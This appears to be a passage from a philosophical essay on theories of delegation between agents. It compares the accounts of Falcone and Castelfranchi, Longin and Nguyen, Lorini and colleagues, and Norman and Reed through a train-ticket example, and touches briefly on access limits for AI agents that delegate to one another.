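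An insincere promise is a more serious problem for the definition. Suppose Ben says yes only to get rid of Anna and does not intend to book. Mutual belief in (l) requires Ben to believe that he intends to book. He does not believe this, so at least one of the ten mutual beliefs is absent and, by the definition, there is no contract. Yet a promise made in bad faith is still binding, and Anna surely has more to complain of than if Ben had meant to book and forgotten.

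The ten mutual beliefs therefore describe an agreement between sincere people well, but they are too demanding as a test of whether the contractor owes anything. A better test would base the commitment on what Ben told Anna rather than on what he privately intended. This would also cover the case where Ben was sincere on Friday but changed his mind on Saturday, since he would still owe her the ticket.

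### When the contractor notices and stays silent

Suppose Ben overhears Anna telling Carla, "Ben always books these." He now knows that Anna is relying on him, but he says nothing. The delegation is still weak, because the conditions for weak delegation concern only Anna's state of mind and don't require Ben to be unaware of it. Ben has not accepted anything, so the delegation has not become strict.

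His silence matters more if he has decided not to book for the team this time. He then knows that Anna's belief in (c) is false and that she would buy a ticket if he told her. Most people would say he ought to warn her, but he would have a similar duty to a stranger about to board the wrong train. He can fulfil this duty by telling Anna to make her own arrangements, which would not be enough if he had agreed to book.

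Two parties can know that they rely on each other without having an agreement. In his foreword to *Trust Theory*, Michael Wooldridge describes turning up to lecture at nine on a Monday morning, trusting that his students will attend, while they get out of bed trusting that he will be there. Each side knows that the other is counting on it, and probably knows that the other knows this too. But unless the students have promised to come, they have no commitment to him of the kind in (h), no matter how many of the other beliefs they share with him.

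Falcone and Castelfranchi have good reason to ask for an explicit agreement. Without one, Ben may be silent because he accepts or because he hopes that Anna will sort it out herself, so she can't be sure that he has committed himself, and he can't be sure what she has concluded. Anna can take his silence as a yes if he has told everyone that he will book for them unless he says otherwise, but then he has openly agreed to that rule beforehand.

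Ben may also behave differently once he knows that Anna is relying on him. He may take more care, or he may resent being taken for granted. *The Socio-cognitive Dynamics of Trust* (2000) deals with how relying on an agent can itself change how trustworthy that agent is, so trust can be self-fulfilling or self-defeating.

The same paper considers clients who account for this effect when they decide to rely on someone. Anna might have raised her voice on purpose, expecting Ben to be more careful if he overheard her. She would then be inducing him to book, which would make the delegation mild.

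### Orders that the contractor cannot refuse

Suppose Anna is Ben's manager and orders him to book her ticket, and he would risk his job by refusing. Falcone and Castelfranchi explicitly include orders in strict delegation, but they also require the contractor, here Ben, to accept the task. It is not obvious that Ben can accept an order he has no real chance to refuse.

One answer is that he accepted when he took the job, by agreeing to follow reasonable instructions about travel. Anna's order specifies what that agreement requires of him this week. He can adopt her goal grudgingly, even if his only reason is fear of losing his job, because adoption does not depend on his motives.

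This does not help with orders outside the job. Suppose Anna threatens to give Ben a bad review unless he drives her to Milan on his day off, and he gives in. He knows what she wants and intends to do it for her, and both of them know this. But if he failed to turn up, it would be strange for Anna to complain that he had broken his word. Courts may likewise refuse to enforce a contract signed under threat. It is at least doubtful that Ben has made a social commitment, so the case is closer to mild delegation, like Gabriela forcing her flatmate to clean.

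This awkwardly puts a threat in the same class as a programme left on a desk. The classification sorts delegations by whether the two agents have an agreement, not by how much pressure the client puts on the contractor.

### Relying on tools

*Trust Theory* describes a trusted agent, in the broadest sense, as any entity whose behaviour can cause an effect. Anna's alarm clock is such an entity, and since (c-bis) does not apply to it, her reliance on it seems to meet the conditions for weak delegation.

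But Anna has to set the alarm, whereas a client who delegates weakly is supposed to have no influence on what the contractor does. A better example would be relying on a church bell that rings at six every morning whatever she does. Because Anna sets the clock to ring at six, her reliance on it is more like mild delegation, although setting a clock is very different from prompting a colleague who might have other plans.

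Anna can't strictly delegate anything to a clock or a bell, because neither can accept a task or commit itself to her. If she buys a ticket on the railway's website and receives a confirmation, her agreement is with the railway company. If the train doesn't run, she can complain to the company, but it would make no sense to say that the website had broken its word. A program with beliefs and goals is a harder case, because Falcone and Castelfranchi define strict delegation by mental states. Such a program could therefore be a party to a contract if it could also form the mutual beliefs and make the commitment.

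### An order of interaction

Weak, mild and strict delegation involve increasing interaction between client and contractor, although the names suggest increasing control. Weak delegation needs no interaction. In mild delegation, the client influences the contractor, and in strict delegation the contractor also accepts the task.

Weak, mild and strict delegation do not rank contractors by how free they are. When Ben books for the team unprompted, he decides whether to book, when, and on which train. Anna did not give him this freedom, and she can't limit it without influencing him, which would mean the delegation was no longer weak. She may be counting on a window seat on the 8:10, but Ben doesn't know that and has no obligation to book it.

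Once Ben has agreed, he can no longer drop the booking without wronging Anna, but the agreement does not determine how much he may decide about her journey. She can ask for a window seat on the 8:10, or for anything that will get her to Milan by noon. He is equally committed in both cases, but he has much more to decide in the second. Prompts also vary in how much they leave Ben to decide. The programme leaves the choice of train to him, whereas a timetable with the 8:10 circled would steer him towards that train.

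Falcone and Castelfranchi mostly treat interaction and freedom separately. In the symposium paper, they say that the contractor's autonomy grows as the client specifies less of the task, gives up or hands over more of the checking, and delegates more decisions. They do not mention interaction there. In the abstract of their 2001 article, however, they include "the strength of delegation with respect to interaction" among the things that play a role in autonomy.

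One way to reconcile the two lists is to say that an agreement limits the contractor's freedom to withdraw but can also allow the contractor to do more. If Anna asks Ben to get her to Milan by whatever means he thinks best and gives him the office card, he may hire a car for her. He would probably not have felt free to do that when he was booking for the team unasked.

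## Whether reliance without a request counts as delegation

Ben is about to order train tickets for the whole team, and Anna is counting on him to get hers, though she hasn't said anything to him. Falcone and Castelfranchi would say that she has weakly delegated buying her ticket to Ben. In ordinary English, though, delegating usually means telling somebody to do something. Dominique Longin and Manh-Hung Nguyen defend a version of this ordinary view in *Delegation as a communicative act*.

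### The case for counting silent reliance

Anna wants a ticket, believes Ben will get her one, and has decided not to buy one herself. An agreement with Ben would add to these attitudes without replacing them. This is the main reason to count her silent reliance as delegation, as Castelfranchi and Falcone do.

Anna also runs the same kind of risk with or without an agreement. If Ben leaves her off the order, she has no ticket, whether or not she asked for one. In their paper on trust and probability, Castelfranchi and Falcone describe relying on someone as a bet that a person avoids by not delegating. They write that a client who relies on another's useful action is already "delegating" part of her own plan. They put the word in quotation marks, perhaps because they knew they were stretching its meaning.

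But the beliefs and goals shared by reliance with and without a request don't show that both are delegation. A borrower and a thief both want a bicycle and believe that they can ride it away, but theft isn't a weak kind of borrowing, because the owner's consent is essential to borrowing. Whether a request is equally important to delegation depends on what the theory should explain. Anna's beliefs and goals are enough to explain why she isn't looking for a ticket, but they can't explain why Ben would owe her one.

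### Delegation as a speech act

Like Falcone and Castelfranchi, Longin and Nguyen describe agents by their beliefs, goals and intentions. They regard commitments and other observable social facts as public expressions of these states. They use "reliance" for a client's decision to exploit someone else's action, and they consider it necessary for delegation but not sufficient.

For them delegation is a speech act, something a person does by communicating, as one promises by saying "I promise". It belongs to the directive type, whose point is to get the hearer to do something. Speech act theory lists the conditions under which such acts succeed. A promise, for example, requires the speaker to intend to keep it. Longin and Nguyen give six conditions for a delegation that the contractor may refuse:

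- Condition A: the client intends the contractor to perform an action, so as to achieve a goal of the client's.
- Condition B: the client thinks it possible that the contractor will perform it.
- Condition C: the client intends to communicate to the contractor that the client is relying on this action.
- Condition D: the client intends to communicate that the contractor has permission to perform it.
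- Condition E: the client has the power and authority to give that permission.
- Condition F: the rules forbid the contractor to perform the action beforehand.

Condition B follows from Condition A because a rational agent can't intend what it believes is impossible. Anna's silent reliance on Ben does not meet Condition C because she does not intend to tell him anything.

In Longin and Nguyen's example, a car owner asks a mechanic to repair the car. The owner relies on the repair, lets the mechanic know this and, as the owner, gives him permission to work on the car.

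When the contractor cannot refuse, an obligation replaces the permission. The client intends to communicate that the contractor now has a duty to act (D′), the client has the authority to impose that duty (E′), and the contractor did not have the duty before (F′). The example is a company president who sends an employee to represent the company at a meeting with journalists.

Longin and Nguyen translate the conditions for the refusable kind into a formula. With A as the client, B as the contractor, α as the delegated action and β as the client's act of communicating, it reads:

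ReqDel(A, B, α, β) = Do(A, β) ∧ Rely(A, B, α) ∧ CommInt(A, B, Rely(A, B, α) ∧ Perm(B, α), β) ∧ Power(A, Perm(B, α), β) ∧ Forbid(B, α)

The client performs β and relies on the contractor to do α. CommInt is a communicative intention, an idea Longin and Nguyen take from the philosopher Paul Grice. The client performs β so that the contractor will believe that the client wants the contractor to believe two things, that the client is relying on α and that the client permits α. The last two parts mean that β has the power to create this permission and that the contractor did not already have it.

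The communicative intention helps distinguish prompts from requests. If Anna leaves the conference programme on Ben's desk and does not want him to guess why, she has no such intention, so Longin and Nguyen's definition excludes this kind of mild delegation as well as weak delegation. If she wants him to recognise that she is relying on him, she has the intention even without speaking.

The formula does not cover the contractor's answer. It can still be true if Ben refuses or Anna's email ends up in his spam folder. Longin and Nguyen acknowledge that they concentrate on the client's state of mind and leave the effects on the contractor for later work. Their notion is narrower than Falcone and Castelfranchi's because it requires communication, but broader than strict delegation because the contractor does not have to accept.

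Longin and Nguyen complain that Falcone and Castelfranchi leave communication implicit and so "miss a crucial point". This is a little unfair, since Falcone and Castelfranchi explicitly mention requests and orders in strict delegation. They left communication out of the general notion because they wanted to explain agreements by something more basic. Norman and Reed think clients often delegate by giving instructions, but they also see no need for a special act of delegating. They want agents to be able to delegate with many existing kinds of message.

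### Did the action have to be off limits?

Longin and Nguyen use Condition F to distinguish delegation from an ordinary request. A request need not change what anyone is allowed to do, but in their view a delegation transfers a prerogative from the speaker to the hearer. This account fits the mechanic, who would have no right to repair a stranger's car unasked, and an assistant who signs letters in Anna's name or collects a registered parcel for her.

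Condition F excludes some of the most ordinary examples of delegation. If booking travel is part of Ben's job, he is allowed to book Anna a ticket before she asks, so by Condition F her request does not delegate anything. The same goes for asking a colleague to take notes at a meeting or water the office plants, which anyone is allowed to do.

Condition F also gives odd results when someone asks twice. The car owner asks on Monday, and the mechanic says he is too busy. The owner asks again on Thursday, and the mechanic agrees. If Monday's permission still stands, only the refused request counts as a delegation under Condition F.

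Part of the trouble may come from the logic, in which an action is permitted exactly when no obligation rules it out. Saying that Ben "has no permission" to water the plants therefore means in the logic that an obligation forbids it, while in ordinary speech it may only mean that nobody has discussed it with him.

It would be better to require only that the client give whatever permission the contractor still lacks. The mechanic would still need the owner's permission, but Ben would need none. Longin and Nguyen could then no longer distinguish sharply between delegating and requesting, but that seems a small loss, since "Anna asked Ben to book her ticket" and "Anna delegated the booking to Ben" can describe the same event.

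The version for orders avoids most of these problems because it requires only that the contractor had no prior duty to act. It still excludes cases where a manager tells an employee to do something the employee's contract already requires.

### Seeing to it that something happens

Unlike Longin and Nguyen, Lorini and colleagues, including Castelfranchi, accept reliance without a request as delegation. They use a logic to work out how it differs from getting somebody to act.

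The main operator in this logic is Stit, short for "sees to it that". Time branches, so at any moment several histories, or complete courses of events, are still open. An agent's choice rules out some of these histories. Stit(B, φ) is true when φ holds on every history that B's present choice leaves open. If Ben sends off the team order with Anna's name on it, her ticket is on order however the rest of the day goes, so he sees to it that her ticket is on order. He does not see to it that she gets a window seat, because on some of the remaining histories the window seats are taken.

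A group can also see to it that φ holds, if its members' choices together guarantee φ. Stit(Ag−A, φ) means that the present choices of everyone except A guarantee φ, whatever A does. The logic also has Bel(A, φ) for "A believes φ", Pref(A, φ) for "A wants φ" and Fφ for "φ holds now or at some later time".

Lorini and colleagues first define what it is to intend that something be the case:

Int(A, φ) = Pref(A, Fφ) ∧ ¬Bel(A, φ) ∧ Bel(A, ¬Stit(Ag−A, Fφ))

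An agent intends φ if it wants φ to come about, does not believe that φ already holds, and believes that the others' choices do not guarantee φ. The last condition, the "dependence belief", rules out intending something that will happen anyway, which some definitions allow. For example, Anna may want the sun to rise on Tuesday, but she can't intend it, because she knows it will rise without her.

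The two kinds of delegation are:

- PassiveDel(A, B, φ) = Pref(A, F Stit(B, φ)) ∧ ¬Bel(A, φ) ∧ ¬Bel(A, ¬Stit(Ag−A, F Stit(B, φ)))
- ActiveDel(A, B, φ) = Pref(A, F Stit(B, φ)) ∧ ¬Bel(A, φ) ∧ Bel(A, ¬Stit(Ag−A, F Stit(B, φ))) ∧ ¬Bel(A, F Stit(Ag−B, φ))

In both passive and active delegation, the client wants the contractor to see to φ and does not believe that φ already holds. A passive delegator thinks it possible that the contractor will see to φ whatever the client does now. An active delegator believes that the contractor will not do so unless the client intervenes, and does not believe that everyone other than the contractor will bring φ about.

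Lorini and colleagues prove two theorems:

- PassiveDel(A, B, φ) → ¬Int(A, φ) ∧ ¬Int(A, Stit(B, φ))
- ActiveDel(A, B, φ) → Int(A, Stit(B, φ))

A passive delegator intends neither the result nor the contractor's bringing it about, while an active delegator intends the contractor to bring it about. Suppose Anna relies on Ben to see to her ticket. To intend that he do so, she would have to believe that he won't do it without her, and a passive delegator by definition lacks that belief. She doesn't intend the ticket itself either, because for all she knows Ben will see to it without her. If Anna is an active delegator, she does believe that Ben won't act without her, and she wants him to see to the ticket. She also doesn't believe that she has a ticket, so she can't believe that Ben has already seen to it. She therefore meets the conditions for intending that he do so.

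This captures a real difference. When Anna waits for the team order, she wants Ben to include her but doesn't plan to make him do so. When she thinks he will forget her, she has to plan how to get him to include her.

### Two awkward cases

The line between passive and active delegation depends on what the client believes, and the definitions don't mention anything the client does. For example, Anna might email Ben to ask him to order her ticket even though she thinks he may already be ordering it. Because she thinks he may do it without her, her delegation is passive, and by the first theorem she does not intend him to order the ticket, even though she is asking him to.

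The opposite problem arises when the contractor will decide later. Ben always draws up the order on Friday, and on Monday Anna is sure that he will include her, though she knows he will be free to leave her off. In the usual models of this logic, a choice on Monday can't separate histories that don't diverge until Friday, so nobody's choice on Monday guarantees the ticket, and Anna knows this. Read strictly, the definitions classify her as an active delegator who intends Ben to act, although she is only waiting. Lorini and colleagues' informal explanation, that the contractor may act independently of the client, fits her case much better than their formula does.

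In slides on the same logic, Lorini and colleagues call it "just a general specification", so perhaps it should not have to settle such cases. They also derive a consequence about third parties from the last part of the definition of active delegation. If Anna believes that Carla will see to her ticket whatever Anna does, Anna can't actively delegate it to Ben. This is too strict, since Anna might ask Ben because Carla already has too much to do.

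### What the logic leaves out of the original theory

Falcone and Castelfranchi's symposium paper is not quite consistent about what a client must believe in weak delegation. The text requires the client only to recognise the possibility that the contractor will act, but the list of conditions requires the client to believe that the contractor will act, and in time. The definition of passive delegation matches the text.

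The list seems right. Thinking that Ben might order a ticket gives Anna a reason to hope for one, but little reason to stop looking. Longin and Nguyen's Condition B also requires only possibility, but this is less of a problem there because people often make requests that they expect others to refuse.

Passive delegation also does not require the client to have the goal of not doing the task herself. Anna could be on her way to the ticket office and still count as a passive delegator if she thinks Ben may get her a ticket anyway. By the first theorem, she would not intend to have a ticket.

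The definition of active delegation doesn't require an agreement, or any belief or commitment on the contractor's side, so it can't separate mild from strict delegation. In their slides, Lorini and colleagues list all three original kinds, mention "some slight differences" and then deal with only two. But the difference between mild and strict delegation matters for working out what Ben owes Anna.

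The table compares how the three accounts classify some of Anna's dealings with Ben. The last column assumes that she thinks he may act unprompted in the first case but not in the others.

| What Anna does | Falcone and Castelfranchi | Longin and Nguyen | Lorini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts on Ben and keeps quiet | Weak delegation | Reliance only | Passive delegation |
| Prompts Ben without wanting him to notice | Mild delegation | Reliance only | Active delegation |
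| Asks Ben to sign a form for her, which he may not otherwise do | Strict delegation once he accepts | Delegation, whatever he answers | Active delegation |
| Asks Ben to book a ticket, which he may do anyway | Strict delegation once he accepts | A request only | Active delegation |

### Words, duties and blame

Much of the dispute over the first row is about terminology. Longin and Nguyen account for Anna's silent reliance but don't call it delegation. Their formula for reliance only requires the contractor's action to be a goal that the client has chosen. It contains no dependence belief, so a passive delegator can rely on someone in their sense, even though their informal Condition A has the client "intend" the contractor's action, which may seem to conflict with the theorem that passive delegators have no such intention. "Reliance" would probably have been a better name for weak delegation,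 since it does not suggest that the contractor has taken on a task.

The accounts disagree in substance about what the client has to believe and whether permissions or duties have to change. Renaming reliance without a request also can't settle whether the contractor can be to blame if nobody communicated anything.

Conte and Paolucci (2004), in *Responsibility for Societies of Agents*, argue that responsibility can arise without any agreement. They define an agent as socially responsible for a harm if it has the power to prevent or reduce that harm, even if it neither caused nor intended it. For example, bystanders who do nothing during a burglary share responsibility for what happens to the victim, and parents can be responsible for what their children do. They call this primary responsibility and distinguish it from task-based responsibility, which an agent has only if it knows of a role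 and willingly accepts it.

The power to prevent a harm includes the ability to foresee it, so Ben is not responsible if he cannot know that Anna is counting on him. But if he has overheard her say so and knows that she is not on his list, he has primary responsibility, because he could warn her.

If Carla overheard the same remark and saw the same list, she could warn Anna just as easily, so she is responsible too, even though Anna was not relying on her. Ben and Carla are responsible because of what they know and can do. Anna's reliance matters because, for Conte and Paolucci, responsible agents on whom others count have to answer for what happens, by giving reasons, repairing the damage or perhaps accepting punishment. Anna will naturally go to Ben first for an explanation.

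If Anna relies on Ben without asking him, her reliance doesn't oblige him to book the ticket, but he may still have a duty to warn her. If she had asked him to book it, he could have refused. Conte and Paolucci hold that agents can't give up primary responsibility at will, so he couldn't refuse a duty to warn her.

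## Open and closed delegation

Delegated tasks can be specified in more or less detail, whether the client asks for them or silently counts on them being done. Anna may want Ben to arrange her trip down to the seat number, or she may only want to be in Milan by noon. Falcone and Castelfranchi treat this level of detail as a separate dimension of delegation. It ranges from closed delegation, in which the client specifies the task completely, to open delegation, in which the client specifies it minimally.

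In closed delegation, the client believes she has specified the task completely and expects the contractor only to execute one or more elementary actions. For example, Anna might tell Ben which train, carriage and seat to book, give him the office card, and ask him only to enter the details on the railway's website.

An action can be elementary for one person and not for another. Buying a ticket on that website is a single step for Ben, who does it every week. A new colleague would have to find the right page, open an account and work out which fare applies, so the same instruction would leave her some planning to do.

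### Leaving the plan open

A client can leave a task open by omitting part of the plan or by letting the contractor judge whether and when to act.

If the delegator leaves out part of the plan, she may delegate an abstract action, a complex action or only a result. "Get me a train ticket" is abstract, because a seat on any train would do. "Arrange my trip" is complex, because it includes the ticket, the hotel and perhaps a taxi. "I need to be in Milan by noon" gives only the result.

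A complex action can still be closed. Anna might hand over the whole trip but prescribe every train and hotel, which would give Ben a long job with nothing to work out. Or she might ask only for a window seat and not care how Ben gets it. Falcone and Castelfranchi would presumably call the second request more open, although it is much smaller. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for delegation among people and AI agents, classifies requests by how fine-grained the objectives are, and separately by how much autonomy the contractor has in pursuing sub-tasks.

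Castelfranchi and Falcone write that in open delegation the contractor "can (or must)" use its autonomy. "Must" seems right for most requests that name only a result. If Ben is told "get me to Milan by noon", he has to choose a train before he can buy a ticket. "Can" suits a request that he could carry out mechanically but doesn't have to, such as "book the first train on the list, or a better one if you see it".

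Many requests are open in some respects and closed in others. *Delegation Mechanisms for Agent Architectural Design* (Faulkner, Dehousse and colleagues, 2005) offers designers of multi-agent systems a model in which a client can delegate a role. The contractor must then fulfil the role's goals but may choose any plan for doing so, which Faulkner and colleagues call the least restrictive kind of delegation. The client can combine it with an obligation to carry out one particular plan. In their example, an agent has the goal of getting some personal data, which it may do however it likes, and an obligation to encrypt the data. Anna does the same when she tells Ben to choose any train he likes but to get a refundable ticket.

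### Leaving the moment open

The second kind of open delegation has the form "If it is the case, do τ". Anna might say, "Book me a room at the station hotel if you think I'll need one." She has chosen the hotel, but Ben has to decide whether the trip calls for a room. Falcone and Castelfranchi describe the contractor as completely free to decide when and how it is the case, because the client has not stated any condition.

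The client could have stated a condition: "If the drivers announce a strike for Tuesday, book me a room at the station hotel for Monday night." This has the form "If q, do τ", with q fully specified. Falcone and Castelfranchi first say that this delegation is not open, because the client has specified everything, although she has delegated some checking.

Castelfranchi and Falcone qualify this in a footnote. The contractor itself tests the condition, so it still has some discretion about whether to perform the task. The test may also be a complex action that needs a plan. To find out about a strike, Ben has to decide which news to trust, how often to look and whether a union's threat counts as an announcement. In this case, according to the footnote, the delegation is open. The text and the footnote seem to conflict, but they can be reconciled if the classification depends on the test. The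 delegation is closed for practical purposes if Ben only has to glance at a departure board, but open if he has to investigate, because Anna has not told him how.

Conditions can also be vague. If the instruction is "if the weather is bad, order a taxi", Ben must decide how much rain counts as bad. He has more freedom than with "order a taxi if it is raining at seven", but less than with "order a taxi if you think I'll need one", which would also let him order one because her suitcase looks heavy.

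A stated condition makes mistakes easier to identify. If the drivers announced a strike and Ben booked nothing, he failed to do what Anna asked. If she instead let him decide whether she needed a room and he decided she didn't, she may think he was wrong, but he has not disobeyed her.

Falcone and Castelfranchi return to timing when they discuss initiative, a word they find ambiguous and too broad. They distinguish helping without a request from a form of initiative they call *motu proprio*, Latin for "of one's own accord". A contractor with this kind of initiative decides when to act, rather than acting on a direct and immediate command, and the client may not know when the right moment is. Suppose Anna asks Ben on Monday for a ticket by Friday. He watches the fares and buys on Thursday, when he thinks they have stopped falling.

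The timing may also depend on the contractor's internal state. Ben might put off the purchase until he has finished the quarterly accounts, because he makes mistakes when he hurries.

An alarm clock also acts without an immediate command, but Anna chose the hour, whereas Ben decides for himself when to buy the ticket. Falcone and Castelfranchi put "decide" in quotation marks here, perhaps because they also had simple programs in mind. A program that buys the ticket when the fare drops below a price Anna has set is closer to the clock than to Ben, because she has stated the condition and it is easy to test.

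Because Ben can choose when to buy the ticket, Anna can't tell whether he is waiting for a better fare or has forgotten when she still has no ticket on Wednesday. If she had told him to buy one at once, she would have known by Monday evening that something was wrong.

### Why clients leave tasks open

One reason for open delegation is preference. Anna may know how to book the trip, but writing down every detail for Ben would take longer than booking it herself. Another reason is lack of skill. She may not know how to claim the office discount or which tickets allow a change of train.

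Falcone and Castelfranchi put most weight on a third reason, the client's ignorance of the world and how it changes. Often nobody could specify the task fully in advance, because part of the plan depends on local and up-to-date knowledge. On Friday, Anna can't know which seats will be left when Ben books, or whether a storm will close the line on Tuesday morning. This differs from a lack of skill, because even the best travel agent in Italy could not know on Friday which platform Ben will need on Tuesday.

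The abstract of *Delegation-based conflicts between client and contractor* makes the general claim that a client who wants to exploit the contractor's local knowledge and ability to adapt cannot fully specify the delegation. This is slightly too strong. Anna could write, "If fewer than ten seats are left in second class, book first class." Ben then uses local knowledge that she lacks, but she has told him exactly what to do with it. The claim holds only for facts she has not thought of in advance, such as a website that offers a cheaper fare to anyone travelling with a colleague.

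Open delegation also has drawbacks. Falcone and Castelfranchi accept that a contractor that can solve problems and choose between alternatives obeys less quickly and less passively, and is more likely to produce a result the client did not expect. If Anna asks only to be in Milan by noon, Ben may find an overnight coach that meets her request and costs a quarter of the train fare. She could rule this out by specifying more, but only if she thought of coaches beforehand.

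### Whether any delegation is completely closed

Falcone and Castelfranchi say, "to be radical", that delegating actions to an autonomous agent always requires some openness, because the agent can't avoid monitoring and adapting its own actions. Even when Anna has given Ben the train and the seat number, he has to notice if he mistypes the date and decide how long to wait before reloading a slow page.

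Hamblin's idea of a strategy lets us state this more exactly. Norman and Reed use it to define when someone satisfies an order whole-heartedly. A complete strategy assigns the agent an action at every later moment, for every course events might take. Norman and Reed remark that no agent can feasibly select one, so an agent instead adopts a partial strategy, a set of complete strategies that would each satisfy the order.

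Norman and Reed do not use these sets to compare open and closed instructions, but the sets suit the purpose. Let Q(i) be the set of all complete strategies by which Ben would satisfy instruction i. If the 8:10 arrives before noon, then

Q(window seat on the 8:10) ⊂ Q(any seat on the 8:10) ⊂ Q(any train arriving by noon).

Each detail Anna adds removes some strategies from the set. To close the task completely, she would have to leave exactly one, which she can't do for the same reason that Ben can't select one himself. Some pairs of instructions can't be ranked by openness. For example, "any seat on the 8:10" and "a first-class seat on any morning train" each allow something the other forbids. Only some tasks can therefore be placed on a single scale from closed to open, although Falcone and Castelfranchi's phrase "any intermediate level" suggests that all of them can.

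Even if no delegation to an autonomous agent is completely closed, the concept of closed delegation can still apply, partly because Castelfranchi and Falcone define it by what the client or the contractor believes. Anna can believe that she has specified everything even if she hasn't. It is probably more useful to call a task closed when the client has settled everything about it that she cares about. Anna doesn't care how often Ben reloads the page, so leaving that to him does not make her request open in any sense that affects her.

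### Delegated searching, planning and choosing

A client who leaves open a practical or "domain" action, such as buying a ticket, also delegates meta-actions such as searching and choosing. According to Falcone and Castelfranchi, the contractor always has to search for and apply a plan, but only sometimes has to decide between alternatives.

If Anna asks Ben to get her to Milan by noon, he looks up the trains, finds the four that arrive in time, picks one and buys the ticket. If three of the four are full, he still has to search but has no choice to make. If Anna instead sends him a list of the four trains and tells him to pick whichever he likes, she has done nearly all the searching and he only has to choose.

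A client can also delegate the meta-actions and keep the domain action. Anna might ask Ben to find out which trains would suit her and then buy the ticket herself. This request can itself be closed, if she names the website he should consult, or open, if she leaves him to decide where to look.

Under Falcone and Castelfranchi's definition, a contractor has discretion about a task when the client has delegated some decision about it.

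### A plan that nobody knows in full

Clients often delegate only part of a plan. Ben needs to know that Anna must be in Milan by noon, but not that she is meeting a supplier. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this partial delegation, and in it the contractor need not know the rest of the client's plan. In open delegation, the client need not know which sub-plan the contractor chooses. If a delegation is both partial and open, the client and contractor collaborate on a plan that they do not share and that nobody knows in full.

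Anna and Ben each know only part of the plan if she delegates only part of the trip and leaves some details of that part to him. If she asked him only to buy the ticket but specified it completely, she would still know the whole plan. If she told him everything about the trip and left all of it to him, he would. But if she asks him only to get her to Milan by noon and he finds a route with a change of trains, he doesn't know about the supplier and she doesn't know about the change.

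Falcone and Castelfranchi regard open delegation as one source of flexibility in plans that involve several agents. When a train is cancelled, Ben can rearrange the route without consulting Anna about the supplier, and she can move the dinner without telling him. Falcone and Castelfranchi add that each part of the plan will be known to at least one agent.

Even so, the parts may not fit together. Suppose Anna intends to bring a heavy display stand, and Ben's route allows her six minutes to change platforms. Because Ben does not know about the stand and Anna does not know about the six minutes, neither realizes that she will miss the second train. To avoid this, one of them would have to tell the other something that seemed irrelevant.

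### Passing the task on

A contractor who has to work out a plan may decide that somebody else should carry it out. In the abstract of their 1998 article, Castelfranchi and Falcone list the possibility of sub-delegation as a separate dimension from the specification of the task. They were right to separate them, because a client may leave the method open but care who does the work, or specify the method and not care who does it. Anna might ask Ben to write a farewell speech for a colleague he has known for years and let him say whatever he wants, but she would not want him to pass the job to Carla. If she asks him to book a train ticket, she may specify every detail and not mind who books it.

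Norman and Reed consider a client who wants to forbid sub-delegation. Suppose Anna gives Ben a report to write because he is the best writer in the team, and wants to keep him from passing it on. She can't forbid the action of delegating, because their logic contains no such action. Norman and Reed leave it out because people delegate in many ways, and they want to allow for all of them. She also can't demand that nobody else end up with the job, because a third person, Carla, may already have been told by her own manager to write the same report.

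Their solution is to add what they call a guard to the instruction. In the notation used earlier, with A as the client, B as the contractor and α as writing the report, it reads:

[T(B, α) ∧ ∀z ¬S(B, T(z, α))] !A

The mark !A shows that the instruction comes from A. The first part makes Ben responsible for the report being written. The second part, the guard, requires that Ben not make any other agent, z, responsible for it. If Carla is already writing one on her manager's orders, Ben has not broken the guard, because he did not make her responsible for it.

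The guard does not quite match the reason for it. Anna chose Ben for his writing, so she wants him to write the report himself, which Norman and Reed could express more simply as performance. The guard would fit better if the report were confidential and Anna wanted to keep Ben from involving anyone else.

Even then, the guard has a gap because it mentions only α, the writing of the report. Ben could ask Carla to collect the sales figures and another colleague to draw the charts, and neither of them would be responsible for α. If the task were a single elementary action, it would have no parts to delegate. But Anna has left the plan open, so Ben decides what the parts are, and she can't name them in her instruction. She would need a broader guard that covers any action contributing to the report.

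A client may also want the contractor to pass the task on. Norman and Reed's example is a customer who rejects some plastering and tells the builder to find someone who can do it properly. The instruction is:

[∃z S(B, T(z, α))] !A

The builder must be responsible for somebody's being responsible for the plastering. By the axiom QT, he is then responsible for the plastering too.

The customer leaves the choice of plasterer to the builder, but she could have named one. Faulkner and colleagues distinguish these cases in an example about conference reviewing. A committee member can't review a paper because its author is a colleague, so the chair requires the member to pass it to an outside expert. Faulkner and colleagues call this "coercive delegation", which is full if the chair names the expert and partial if the member may choose. So an order to delegate can be closed or open, like any other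 order.

Their model also limits how many times a task can be passed on. Each delegation has a depth, a number that falls by one each time the task is passed on. A contractor who receives a task with a depth of 0 can't delegate it. For example, the chair gives committee members the right to open submitted papers, with a depth of 1. A member who lacks the expertise for a paper can pass this right to an outside expert, who receives it with a depth of 0 and so can't pass it on. The chair monitors the arrangement because the member doesn't know the expert well.

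The same limit appears in *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026), a framework for deciding what AI agents may access. Such agents can find and enlist other agents while running, so designers can't list in advance every agent that will work on a task. In one example, an agent writes code and gets another agent to submit it to a shared repository. Ibrahim and Li include "depth-bounded delegation" among six types of delegation. With a bound of K = 0, an agent may not delegate further, and with K = 1, delegation may go one step further.

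Ibrahim and Li leave the optional bound out of their core model, but explain how to add it when K is small. The core model instead lets an agent open a document only if a chain of delegations connects the agent to a user who may open that document and the agent has an active session in the area where the document belongs. Ibrahim and Li also want authority to narrow at each step of the chain, but they let each system's designers decide which of two permissions is narrower.

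Narrowing the authority an agent can pass on probably protects the user better than limiting the number of delegation steps. With K = 1, an agent could still pass its full authority to twenty others, as long as none of them passed it on. A limit on access differs from Norman and Reed's guard, which concerns responsibility for the work. For example, if Ben may not share the office card, he can still ask Carla to buy the ticket with her own card, unless Anna has forbidden that as well.

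### When client and contractor disagree about what is open

Suppose Anna tells Ben, "Book the usual." She means a window seat on the 8:10 train, so she believes she has specified the task completely. Ben remembers that she took the 8:10 in March and the 9:10 in May, so he believes she has left the choice of train to him.

Falcone and Castelfranchi define both closed and open delegation from the client's point of view and from the contractor's. The client's depends on what she believes she is delegating, and the contractor's on what he believes he is adopting. Anna's request is therefore closed for her and open for Ben, and both descriptions are correct. Falcone and Castelfranchi warn that client and contractor may interpret a specification differently, or at different levels of detail, and that this can lead to misunderstanding and conflict.

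The table gives the four combinations, supposing that on this occasion a later train would suit Anna better.

| | Ben believes the train is settled | Ben believes he may choose |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna believes the train is settled** | He books the 8:10, as she expects | He books the 9:10, and she is surprised |
| **Anna believes Ben may choose** | He books the 8:10, and she wonders why he didn't think | He books the 9:10, as she hoped |

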